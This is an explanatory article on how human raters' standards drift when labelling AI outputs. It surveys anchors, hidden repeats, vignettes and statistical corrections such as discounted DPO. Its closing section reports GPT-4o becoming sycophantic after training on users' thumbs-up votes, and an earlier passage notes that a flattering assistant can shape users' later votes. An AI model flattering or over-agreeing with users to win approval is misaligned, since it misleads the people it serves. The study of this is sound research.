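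Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO largely ignores examples whose implied reward r is very far from the reference point z₀, which protects it from some wrong labels. Examples with r close to z₀ have the most influence. As raters' standards rise, the labels of middling replies will probably change first, and if r for those replies is close to z₀, the drifted labels will be among those the model learns from most.

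## Anchors, fixed references and hidden repeats

Developers can't tell from a label alone whether it has drifted. To detect drift, they need raters to repeatedly judge an item that stays the same, because any change in its score must then come from the raters or from the other items around it. Audio engineers have included such fixed items in their listening tests for years, and survey researchers use a similar method.

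### A hidden original and two bad copies

MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor") is a common way to compare codecs, the programs that compress sound. The International Telecommunication Union publishes the rules in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). A listener gets several versions of a recording about ten seconds long, switches between them freely and scores each from 0 to 100. She can also play the original, labelled "reference". The versions she scores include an unlabelled copy of the original and two deliberately damaged copies, the anchors. One anchor lacks all sound above 3.5 kHz and sounds very dull, and the other lacks all sound above 7 kHz.

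The fixed versions give listeners a shared idea of what the scale covers and help the organisers check the listeners. The rules exclude anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings. The rules also recommend having listeners rate some items twice to measure their consistency. The ITU notes that most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to flaws after frequent exposure, which is a kind of drift.

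### Linking two sessions

Fixed items also make it possible to convert scores from one session to the scale of another. Suppose that in January raters give a weak model's saved replies an average of 3.0 out of 5 and a strong model's saved replies 4.6. In June they rate the same replies again, and the averages are 1.9 and 4.6. The weak anchor has lost more than a point and the strong one nothing, much like the worst and best voices when Cooper and Yamagishi narrowed the range of their listening tests. A new model scores 3.2 in June. To find what it would have scored in January, the developer works out how far it lies between the two anchors now, and takes the same position between their old scores:

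position = (3.2 − 1.9) / (4.6 − 1.9) = 0.48

January score = 3.0 + 0.48 × (4.6 − 3.0) = 3.77

With only one anchor, the developer has to assume that every score moved by the same amount. Using the weak anchor, the developer would add 1.1 points, which raises the new model's score from 3.2 to 4.3 but also raises a June score of 4.6 to 5.7 on a scale that stops at 5. Using the strong anchor, the developer would conclude that nothing had changed and leave the new model's score at 3.2. The developer can't tell from either anchor alone that raters have stretched the scale, so that a one-point difference in June corresponds to only 0.59 points in January.

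The anchors need plenty of ratings too. If all five averages in this example have a standard error of 0.1, the converted score's standard error is about 0.10, compared with 0.06 if the anchors' averages were known exactly. Any error in the anchors' averages also affects every converted score from that session, so collecting more ratings of the new models won't remove it.

### Why fixed anchors are not enough

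The conversion assumes that scores between the anchors shifted linearly. Zieliński (2015) showed in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* that this assumption can fail badly. He made copies of a jazz-rock recording by cutting off its high frequencies at different points, and 120 people each scored eleven versions. Six versions, including the original and both anchors, were the same for everyone. The other five were fairly good for half of the listeners and poor for the rest.

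The low anchor stayed near the bottom of the scale and the original near the top, but the scores in between shifted. The 7 kHz anchor scored 27.3 points lower when rated among good versions than among poor ones. A developer who used the low anchor and the original to align the two groups' scores would have found little to correct.

Parducci's range–frequency formula predicts almost exactly this. The best and worst versions were the same for both groups, so the anchor's position in the range didn't change. But the anchor ranked above two of the ten other versions in the good set and seven of the ten in the poor set. With equal weight on range and rank, the formula predicts a gap of 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.25, or 25 points out of 100.

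Zieliński had suspected that the screen layout contributed to the effect, since a row of sliders might tempt people to space them evenly, but showing one slider at a time did not reduce it. Earlier studies with experienced listeners found shifts of up to 17 and 22 points, so experience may help a little. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) tested more than 120 inexperienced listeners and found that the words printed along the scale seem to matter less than the mix of recordings.

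A third anchor in the middle would at least expose the problem. Suppose the developer in the earlier example also has a set of middling replies that scored 3.9 in January and 3.0 in June. The straight-line conversion turns that 3.0 into 3.65, which is 0.25 too low, so the relation between January and June scores is not a straight line. A conversion based on the middle and strong anchors instead turns the new model's 3.2 into about 3.99. More anchors would capture the curve better but take more of the raters' time.

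The developer can also fix what raters compare each sample with. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners score one codec at a time against the same reference and anchor, with no other codec present to affect the score. They then used those two fixed points to rescale the scores. In one experiment with four codecs of fairly high quality, the results came within about half a point of those from a full MUSHRA test. They recommend the method for tracking quality over long periods, although they did not test it over months.

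The choice of anchor still mattered. When Lechler and Balić used a better one, the codecs' scores fell and two of them swapped places, which the researchers could not explain. Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky (2015), in *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener*, found that listeners shifted their scale by up to 60% of the change in the anchor. A 5-point change in the anchor could therefore shift the scale by up to 3 points, enough to confuse a comparison between two good systems. The ITU also says that any anchors organisers add to the standard ones should not be used to rescale results between tests.

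### References that are no longer the best

MUSHRA treats the original as perfect. This makes sense for a compressed song, which can't be more faithful than the original, but not for a synthetic voice, which may be more pleasant than the human recording used as the reference. For *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. In blind comparisons, listeners slightly preferred the best synthetic Tamil voice to the human one. In a MUSHRA test, where they knew which recording was the reference, the synthetic voice scored 71 and the hidden human recording 85. When the researchers didn't identify the reference, the scores were 77 and 79.

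The same thing could happen if a developer showed raters an expert's answer and called it the ideal. Raters might mark a better answer down for being different. The MUSHRA rule for excluding listeners would make this worse by removing anyone who found the expert's answer second best. A human answer can still serve as a fixed item if raters don't know which one it is.

A low-quality anchor also needs flaws similar to those of the systems being rated. In Hindi, the muffled 3.5 kHz copy of the human voice scored 71, above all three synthetic voices in the main test, probably because it kept the speaker's natural rhythm. By analogy, an answer cut off midway would be a poor anchor for today's models, whose mistakes are usually fluent. Raters could keep giving it the lowest mark for years while becoming much stricter about invented facts.

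### Vignettes and the then-test

Survey researchers face a harder version of the problem when they ask people to rate their own lives. No two respondents have the same life to rate, but researchers can give them the same descriptions of other people's lives. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) called these descriptions anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same imaginary people, so differences in those ratings show how respondents use the scale.

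Suppose two people each rate their say in government as 3 out of 5. The first gives a 2 to an imaginary citizen with little influence and a 4 to one with a moderate amount, so she places herself between them. The second gives the same two citizens a 1 and a 2, so she places herself above both. The simplest correction discards the 3s and keeps only these relative positions. In the survey by King and colleagues, people in China at first appeared to have more say in politics than people in Mexico. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* explains that the correction reversed the order because Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counts as having a say.

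Correcting ratings with vignettes assumes that people judge the imaginary citizens by the same standard as themselves, and that they all understand each description in the same way. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* reports that odd differences between countries commonly disappear after correction, and that people within a country also use scales differently depending on their sex, education and work. But more sensible results don't prove the assumptions. In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both on older people in England, using detailed measures of physical and mental functioning. The data contradicted both, although a weaker test did not reject the first assumption for mental functioning. Vignettes therefore seem more useful for showing that standards differ than for working out a precise correction.

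Quality-of-life researchers use another method, the then-test, to follow the same person over time. Suppose a patient rates her energy as 5 out of 10 before treatment and 5 again afterwards, so the treatment seems to have done nothing. The researcher then asks her to look back and rate her energy before treatment, and she says 3. Researchers count the gap between her original 5 and this 3 as scale recalibration, because both ratings describe the same period. They count the gap between the 3 and her current 5 as real improvement, because she gave both ratings by her present standard.

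This works only if she remembers her earlier state well. The psychologist Geoffrey Norman objected in 2003 that people may instead infer their earlier state from how they feel now and how much they think they must have changed. A patient who has been through an unpleasant treatment and believes it worked would then rate her earlier state as worse than it was, and the then-test would show an improvement that never happened. In 2006, Carolyn Schwartz and colleagues reviewed then-test studies and found mostly small shifts, and faulty memory could account for some of them.

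The developer can save AI outputs, so Ana can reread the chatty reply from day 1 instead of relying on memory. But rereading shows only how she reacts now. To tell whether she has become a stricter rater or enjoys the reply less, the developer would have to ask how much she enjoyed it on day 1, by today's standard, and few people could answer that about one reply from a month ago. It is probably better to have her rate saved replies in several styles. If her ratings fall only for the chatty ones, a general change in how she uses the scale can't explain the drop.

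### Fixed items for AI models

The simplest fixed item for a developer is an old model that never changes. Raters compare each new model's replies with the old model's, and the win rates form a series over time. If raters become stricter in a way that affects both replies equally, the win rate doesn't change.

Comparisons against a fixed old model become less informative as new models improve. Suppose two new models are 4 and 4.4 points ahead of the old one on the Bradley–Terry scale. In 500 comparisons each against the old model, they should win about 491 and 494 times, and a difference of three wins could easily be chance. If raters compared the two new models directly, the better one should win about 299 times out of 500, which is clear evidence that it is better. Votes between related models are also more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, so an old baseline from the same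 company may exaggerate a new model's progress compared with an unrelated baseline.

A developer can replace a baseline that always loses, but should first have the same raters compare the old and new baselines in one session. This comparison links the old scores to the new ones, and each further replacement adds another link and some error. With 500 fairly even comparisons per link, the standard error is about 0.09 for one link and 0.18 for four.

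Win rates against a baseline are also ambiguous, because a new model may win more often when it is better or when raters have come to value what it does well. Re-rating a frozen set of old pairs isolates the change in raters. The replies are the same both times, so if raters chose the warmer reply in 60% of pairs in January and 50% in June, something about the raters or the session must have changed. The rest of the session should be similar both times, or the other replies could cause the difference.

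The set of repeated pairs has to be large. Retests of AI outputs suggest that people change between about a sixth and a third of their answers through inconsistency alone. If they change 30%, the standard error of the net shift is √(0.3/N) for N repeated pairs, or 3.9 percentage points with 200 pairs and 1.7 with 1,000. A developer would need about 2,600 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point shift, which a weak training penalty could magnify into a 27-point change in behaviour. A few dozen repeats can reveal careless raters, but they are too few to detect a slight shift in taste.

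The developer should also choose the frozen pairs at random. If they choose the pairs with the clearest winners, some of those margins will be large partly by chance, and they will tend to shrink on the second rating even if the raters haven't drifted.

### Repeats that people don't notice

A hidden repeat works only if the rater doesn't recognise it. A rater who recognises a reply may repeat her old answer to look consistent, even if she now feels differently, which would hide the drift. She may also treat the item as a test and read it more carefully than the rest. A memorable poem is therefore a worse repeat than an ordinary answer about train tickets. Changing the identifiers, swapping the two sides of a pair and leaving days or weeks between the ratings all make recognition less likely, and the time gap is needed anyway to detect slow drift. At the end, the developer can ask raters which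 items they recognised and compare the ratings of those items with the others.

Comparing average ratings of a repeated item can overstate how consistent raters are. Varadhan and colleagues included one synthetic voice twice in the same listening test, and its two averages were 69.0 and 68.5. The group as a whole was consistent within the test, but individual listeners may not have been, since their changes can cancel out in an average. Both copies were also available at once, so there was no time for drift.

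Training can also draw attention to the fixed items. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), a study of a public collection of audio ratings, describes a group of listeners who scored the 7 kHz anchor unduly low, close to the much worse 3.5 kHz anchor. A change in the training strongly affected another group's scores. The study suggests that telling listeners about "anchors" in the instructions may influence how they score them.

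An anchor can lose its appeal through repetition even if no rater recognises it. Suppose the fixed reply is chatty and raters see it every week until its jokes become tedious. Its average rating falls from 6 to 4, and the developer, assuming that raters have become stricter, adds two points to every other reply. If plain replies have kept their appeal, they now score two points too high. If raters have also tired of new chatty replies, the correction hides a change the developer needed to know about. The assumptions behind vignettes fail here for AI outputs because the fixed item no longer means the same thing to the rater.

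A large bank of anchors reduces the problem, since each rater sees any one anchor only rarely. The developer can also avoid repeats within a person altogether by splitting the saved replies at random into halves X and Y, and the raters into two groups. The first group rates X in January and Y in June, while the second does the reverse. Nobody reads the same reply twice, yet every reply gets ratings in both months, so the difference between the months can't come from recognising or tiring of a particular text. Raters can still tire of a style that they meet everywhere, but that is drift the developer wants to measure. However, the design can't show how consistently each person rates the same reply.

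### Telling raters how to judge

Developers can use fixed items to detect a change in how people judge, and can try to prevent one by telling raters what to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether this works when people compare short clips of a delivery game. Every move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50.

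People can compare such clips by more than one rule. Suppose a van starts six moves from the goal. In one clip it makes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In the other it makes three moves straight towards the goal and scores −3. The first clip is better by partial return, which is the total earned within the clip. The second is better by regret, which is the amount lost through poor decisions, because the van has wasted no moves and can still finish with 44 points. In the first clip the van ends nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most 39. Most reward-learning methods assume that people use partial return. If people use regret, the reward model is trained on a wrong interpretation of their choices.

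The researchers taught everyone the game's scoring and tried three ways to move people towards one of two rules, partial return or regret. They displayed each clip's value under that rule on screen, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. Control groups saw no figures, had no training in either rule and, in the question experiments, answered "Which path do you prefer?"

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Shift in choices towards the rule | Learned reward compared with control |
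|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Partial return | Clear | Better |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | Clear | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Clear | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Clear | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Clear | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | None | Better |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but significant | Better |
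| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not significant | Better |

Showing raters the figures on the screen worked best, but the developer must already know the true scores to do this, which would make the raters unnecessary. Training is more practical, but training people to judge by regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring and because people in the control group already judged largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

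The question about decision-making did not help reliably. The researchers tried it again in a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, so that a good decision can have a bad result. The shift was again not significant, and the learned reward was better than the control group's only with larger datasets. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people judge a clip by how much it had improved the van's prospects, luck included. Instead, it significantly shifted them towards judging by regret. A developer therefore can't predict a question's effect from its wording.

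The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per condition, and the significance tests compared individual answers, which overstates the evidence if each person tends to answer the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the rules lead to different judgments only for sequences of decisions, whereas most training of language models uses single replies. The distinction should matter more for agents that do long tasks, where a rater might reward either a lucky result or a sensible plan.

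The experiments show that a new question can change the labels while people's goals stay the same. If a developer rewrites the instructions between January and June, the resulting change in labels could look just like drift. To measure how much of the difference comes from the question, the developer could have some raters judge the frozen pairs under the old wording and others under the new wording, in the same week. The experiments did not track anyone over time, so they don't show whether a precise question keeps standards steady for months.

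## Statistical models that separate drift from quality

Anchors and clearer instructions help only with ratings that a developer has yet to collect. For existing ratings, the developer needs a statistical model to estimate how much of each rating came from the output and how much from the rater's standard that day. Separating the two requires an assumption about one of them, and researchers have made very different assumptions.

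### Two unknowns and one score

Suppose the average rating of an assistant's replies falls from 5.2 in January to 4.9 in June. For any month t we can write

average rating(t) = quality(t) + leniency(t)

The replies may have become 0.3 points worse, or the raters 0.3 points harsher. Or the replies may have improved by 0.5 while the raters became 0.8 harsher. These explanations all fit the data equally well, because we can add any amount to quality in a given month and subtract it from leniency without changing the predicted ratings. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A million more ratings would measure the 4.9 more exactly but would not show how much of it comes from quality and how much from leniency.

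Separating drift from quality takes information that holds one of them fixed. Anchors and hidden repeats hold quality fixed, because a saved reply doesn't change. Randomly assigning replies to rating dates also works. If the developer saves every reply from January to June and shuffles them together before scheduling them for rating, average quality is about the same on every rating date, so any trend in the ratings must come from the raters or their working conditions.

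Another way to measure drift is to compare veteran raters with new ones, but this works only if the newcomers start with the same standard the veterans started with. Suppose veterans who started in January give a set of replies 4.6 in June, and newcomers give the same replies 5.0. If both groups started with the same standard, the gap of 0.4 measures the effect of five months' work. The Arena votes suggest they may not have, because people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. If the June newcomers started out 0.3 points harsher than the veterans did, the veterans have become 0.7 points harsher since January, and the comparison picks up only 0.4 of that.

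Comparisons cancel overall leniency, but if warm replies start to win fewer of them, the cause is just as unclear.

### Recovering the impression behind a rating

In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (2010), Mozer, Pashler and colleagues tried to remove the influence of recent items from each rating. In two experiments with 76 people each, participants rated the size of the gap between two dots. This task solved the identification problem because the researchers knew the true gaps, so they could learn how errors depended on what a person had just seen and answered.

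One method used regression to estimate the true gap from the current and recent ratings, with weights chosen to bring the estimates as close as possible to the truth. Suppose, for example, that ratings lean towards the previous rating, and the best correction subtracts 0.2 points for each point the previous rating was above 5 and adds 0.2 for each point it was below. A 6 that follows a 9 then becomes 5.2, and a 6 that follows a 1 becomes 6.8.

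This correction relies on the previous rating, which was itself distorted. The person's actual previous impression may be a better guide, but nobody observed it. The researchers therefore also used a chain model, called a conditional random field, which treats the impressions as a sequence of hidden values and estimates them together. Suppose each point by which an impression exceeds 5 lowers the next rating by 0.3 points, and a person gives three ratings of 8, 5 and 5. Nothing came before the first item, so its impression was 8. That lowered the second rating by 0.9, so the second impression was 5.9. This in turn lowered the third rating by about 0.3, so the third impression was about 5.3. Real ratings also contain noise, so the model estimates the most probable sequence as a whole, and a later rating can change its estimate of an earlier impression.

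These techniques cut the error in people's judgments by more than 20%, but they need true answers to learn from. In 2011, Mozer, Benjamin Link and Harold Pashler published a version that works without them. It starts with a guess at people's impressions, estimates from them how strongly recent items affect ratings, revises the impressions accordingly, and repeats. It also compares ratings of the same item in different contexts. If a film gets lower ratings after good films than after bad ones, the difference shows how much the context matters. The researchers reported improvements for ratings of gaps between dots, films judged from an advertisement, and the morality of actions.

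To use either version, a developer must know who gave each rating and in what order, which many preference datasets don't record. The methods also aim to recover the person's impression of an output, which is not the same as its quality. If Ana has tired of jokes, her impression of the chatty reply is lower than it was on day 1, and even a perfect correction would leave it low. These models suit influences that last for a few items, but they would leave most slow drift in place.

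### Scores as running ranks

A judge at a skating competition has to score each skater before seeing the next. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, assume that such a judge scores each item only by its rank among those seen so far:

score of item t = (rank among the first t items) / (t + 1) + noise

Rank 1 is the worst. The first item gets 1/2 however good it is, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady prove that this scoring rule estimates each item's final position with the smallest squared error when the judge knows nothing about the pool in advance.

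But it can put items in the wrong order. Here are five items without noise:

| Position in the sequence | True rank | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (worst) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 (best) | 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last item is better than the first but scores lower because it followed three good ones. Any other formula based only on an item's rank among those seen so far would also make such mistakes. Suppose four items are numbered from worst (1) to best (4). In the order 1, 3, 4, 2, the last item is second from the bottom and should score above the first. In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item is third from the bottom and should score below the first. The first item has nothing to be ranked against, so it gets the same score in both orders. The formula would therefore have to score an item third from the bottom lower than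 one second from the bottom, which makes no sense.

The correction inverts the formula by multiplying each score by t + 1 and rounding to the nearest possible rank. It then inserts the item at that rank in a growing list. For the last item in the table, 0.33 × 6 rounds to 2, so it goes second from the bottom, which is its correct position. If noise had raised its score to 0.40, the result would be 2.4, which still rounds to 2.

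The method makes mistakes when there is more noise. If the items are in random order, the average size of these mistakes grows only in proportion to the noise, and no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ranking by the raw scores does much worse for early items. The first item always scores about a half, so it ends up near the middle of the list even when it is the best or worst of thousands.

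Wang and Pananjady tested their assumptions by showing online workers circles one at a time and asking which tenth of the whole set each belonged to. In one experiment, 25 workers saw five small circles and then five large ones, while another 25 saw the five large ones twice. The first group rated the large circles 9.0 out of 10 on average. The second group rated them 7.9 the first time and 6.8 the second. The later ratings were more accurate, because the correct average for a set of only those circles was 5.5. A downward trend in ratings can therefore mean that raters are learning the scale.

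In another experiment, 50 workers saw circles in the order shown in the table. Only 10 rated the last circle above the first. At the end, 25 workers remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of them had not rated it higher.

The correction improved the ranking in this experiment. But when 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order, the raw scores were already good and the correction made the results worse. The workers already had some idea of the likely sizes from the instructions and the size of their screens.

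To allow for such knowledge, the method can include n₀ imagined items that the worker saw beforehand, which changes the divisor to n₀ + t + 1. With n₀ at 10, the first item can score anything from 1/12 to 11/12, so its score already contains information and the correction changes the scores less. With n₀ at 5 or 10, the method did better than the raw scores in the experiment where workers saw large circles twice. Wang and Pananjady suggest estimating n₀ from trials where the true order is known, or choosing the value that makes two judges of the same sequence agree most closely, though they have not tested the second idea.

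A paid rater who has read thousands of AI replies would have a large n₀, so the method would have little to correct. Wang and Pananjady make a similar point about full-time exam essay graders, for whom an occasional calibration essay works well. They recommend using the corrected ranking to identify particular cases for review, not to replace the scores.

### Baselines that move

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) models how film ratings change over months or years, which neither of the previous two models does. It uses more than 100 million ratings that Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005.

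He begins with a baseline for each user and each film. Suppose the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than the average film, and a critical user named Joe usually gives 0.3 less than the average user. The predicted rating is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3, or 3.9. Koren then lets the baselines change:

predicted rating(t) = average + user baseline(t) + film baseline(t) × user scale(t)

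The user baseline has a lasting part, a gradual trend and an adjustment for each day. The film baseline has a lasting part and an adjustment for each stretch of several weeks. The user scale allows for people who spread their ratings more widely at some times than at others. If Joe's baseline slips from −0.3 to −0.5 over two years while *Titanic*'s rises to 0.6, and his scale stays at 1, the prediction becomes 3.8. If he is in a bad mood one day and rates everything 0.4 lower, the prediction for that day drops to 3.4.

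The full model also includes Joe's personal taste as a list of numbers, which Koren multiplies with a matching list for the film. He lets Joe's list change over time but keeps the film's list fixed, because "items, unlike humans, are static in their nature".

Letting the baselines and scale change over time reduced the typical prediction error from 0.980 stars to 0.956. That is close to the 0.951 of Netflix's own recommender, even though these baselines contain nothing about which kinds of film a person likes. Netflix offered a prize for reducing its recommender's error by 10%. The later journal version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* reports that the winning team needed almost three years to reach 0.855, and that Koren's methods played a central role.

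The average rating in the data also jumped suddenly in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Lecture slides from the University of California, San Diego attribute the jump to a change in Netflix's interface. Thousands of old films can't have improved at once, so a rise across the whole catalogue must come from changes in the viewers, the site or which films people chose to watch.

Koren also found that films got higher ratings as they aged, which is harder to interpret. Viewers may come to appreciate a film more, or the people who seek it out years later may mainly be its admirers. His model can predict the ratings well under either explanation. It also has the ambiguity described earlier. If we raised every user baseline by 0.2 in some month and lowered every film's contribution by the same amount, the predictions would not change. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that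 it has divided the ratings correctly between users and films.

The division is more credible for films than it would be for AI outputs. The average film in the data has about 5,600 ratings, spread over years, while most AI replies get only one. A developer could give a baseline to each model version instead of each reply. This would work on a site like Arena, where people keep voting on old versions after new ones appear, but not if raters judged each version only in the month of its release.

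Koren also tried the simpler approach of giving older ratings less weight. Accuracy improved as he weakened this discount, and was best with no discount at all. People's tastes had changed, but much of each person's old taste remained, and old ratings also helped show which films appeal to the same people. With few ratings per person, losing these patterns reduced accuracy more than discounting outdated tastes improved it.

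### Discounting old preferences

Researchers who train language models have had more success with discounting, at least in simulations. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Meta used for Llama 3, which makes the preferred reply in each comparison more likely relative to the rejected one. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

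loss = − sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(τ × (change for preferred reply − change for rejected reply))

Each "change" is the logarithm of the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the starting model, and τ is the penalty weight, written as β in earlier formulas. The part from the logarithm of σ onwards is ordinary DPO. The weight in front is new. In it, t is the date of the comparison, T is the present and γ is a number below 1.

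Suppose the data cover 100 time steps, T is 101 and γ is 0.95. A comparison from step 100 has a weight of 0.95⁰ = 1. For a comparison from step 50, the exponent is 101 − 50 − 1 = 50, so the weight is 0.077. It takes 13 comparisons from step 50 to influence the model as much as one from step 100. A comparison from step 1 has a weight of 0.006 and almost no influence.

If preferences haven't changed, this weighting wastes data. A hundred equal batches weighted this way contain about as much information as 39 unweighted ones. In a test without drift, the method still did as well as ordinary DPO, perhaps because it had plenty of labels.

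Son and colleagues had no labels from people whose preferences had really changed, so they created drift in three existing datasets. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and measured how often it identified the reply that the newest preferences favoured.

| Simulated drift | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers to opinion questions move gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians | Above 60% correct, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO |
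| One reward model supplies the early labels and another suddenly takes over | Up to about 20 points better than ordinary DPO |
| Labels move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points better than ordinary DPO |

The advantage was largest when the change was drastic and recent, because ordinary DPO then learned mainly from outdated labels. Adding the date to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn the trend, did not help much.

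These simulated changes are far larger than any drift that researchers have measured in people's choices between AI outputs. In the test with two reward models, discounting made little difference unless more than 70% of the pairs switched winner, but on Arena the stronger model's share of decided votes held steady through 2024. The size of the simulated changes probably also explains why Koren got the opposite result. His users' tastes changed partly and gradually, so their old ratings were still useful, whereas many of the old labels in these simulations no longer matched current preferences.

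In the experiments on helpfulness and safety with a sudden change, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer with real labels would not know. For a change at step 80, their formula gives 0.77. The exact value may not matter much, though, because in a simple mathematical simulation any γ from 0.5 to 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy.

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one, assuming a simplified kind of model and a known maximum amount of drift. The limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Without drift, the limit for standard methods shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes four times as many.

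### When the newest preference is the wrong one

Discounting assumes that the latest labels are the right ones to follow, so it doesn't separate drift from quality. Son and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, and cite a 2024 analysis by Micah Carroll and colleagues that sets out several goals a developer could pursue when people's preferences change.

If the change in Ana's preference is lasting, her old labels should get less weight. If she is only bored with the jokes, following her latest labels would remove a feature that new users like. The risk is greater with paid raters, who may tire of a style sooner than users do. Suppose they choose the warm reply 60% of the time for 90 steps, then tire of the style and choose it 40% of the time for the last ten. If all labels count equally, the warm reply's share is 58%. With γ at 0.95, the last ten steps get 40% of the total weight,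 and the share drops to 52%. Users who read only a few replies a day might well still choose the warm reply 60% of the time.

The newest labels can also be wrong because something has influenced the raters. If a flattering assistant has taught its users to expect praise, their later votes will favour praise. Discounting their earlier votes would then train the next model on a preference that the last model created. Harm labels should also keep the older standard if raters have become stricter only because serious cases are rarer.

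A developer who knows that the recent labels are the problem could still use the method. Son and colleagues point out that the weights can centre on any date, with less weight for labels before and after it. But the developer can't tell from the dates and choices alone whether raters learned something, got bored or were influenced in some way. Finding out takes other evidence, such as a retest after a break or labels from people who had not used the assistant.

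### Inferring a rater's reward from a few choices

A newer approach tries to follow changing preferences without retraining the reward model each time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a model a short list of a person's choices as input, which the model uses to predict the person's next choice. A developer could keep up with drift by supplying only recent choices.

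Sun and colleagues assume that a person's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of known features, such as 2 × warmth + 1 × brevity, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They argue that inferring a new person's weights from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", even with unlimited data, because each label shows only which reply the person preferred, not by how much.

Their proof covers only a very simple one-layer model, which averages the pattern in a person's choices and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers. Choice probabilities flatten out as preferences become stronger, so doubling all of a person's weights does not double the pattern, and no fixed multiplication can undo this for everyone. But the Bradley–Terry formula can be inverted to calculate the size of the gap between two replies from how often someone picks one over the other. A standard logistic regression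 on enough of a new person's choices would therefore recover the weights, as long as the replies vary enough in their features.

To get around the obstacle, Sun and colleagues add the time that each choice took. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person's leaning wanders at random but moves on average towards the better reply, faster when the gap is larger. The person answers when the leaning reaches a fixed limit on either side. Large gaps therefore produce quick decisions. In this model

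reward gap = ½ × average choice / average time

where a choice counts as +1 for one reply and −1 for the other. The times below are in the model's own units:

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better reply | Average choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

As the gap grows from 3 to 6, choices hardly change, but response time falls by almost half. Response times are therefore most informative about strong preferences, where choices alone give little information about the size of the gap.

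In simulations, the simple model predicted 94% of choices correctly for people like those in its training data but only 78% for people with unfamiliar preferences. With response times, its accuracy fell to 88% for the first group and rose to 89% for the second. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that the proof does not cover, showed a similar pattern, and its accuracy for people with unfamiliar preferences rose from 69% to 88%.

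The researchers also used real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices from a person who was not in the training data, GPT-2 predicted 63% of that person's other choices correctly without response times and 71% with them. With only four choices, adding response times raised its accuracy from 58% to 61%. The experiment did not follow anyone as their taste changed, so it is evidence about adapting to a new rater and only indirectly about drift.

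Response times would be harder to use for AI outputs. The formula requires averages, so Sun and colleagues assume that several people with the same preferences judge each pair. The formula also treats the whole response time as time spent deciding, which is more reasonable for a picture of a snack than for two long replies that a rater has to read first. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to measure or collect in practice.

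Response times can drift too. If practice cuts a rater's response times by a third while her choices stay the same, the formula multiplies every estimated reward gap by 1.5, and her preferences seem to have grown stronger. A tired rater who clicks without reading would add very large estimated gaps in random directions. A developer would have to correct the response times for changes in the rater before using them to correct the labels.

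## Ratings given later, and feedback from the same people over time

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began restoring the earlier version because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first account of the mistake, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

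OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Before release, some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model on the strength of the users' response.

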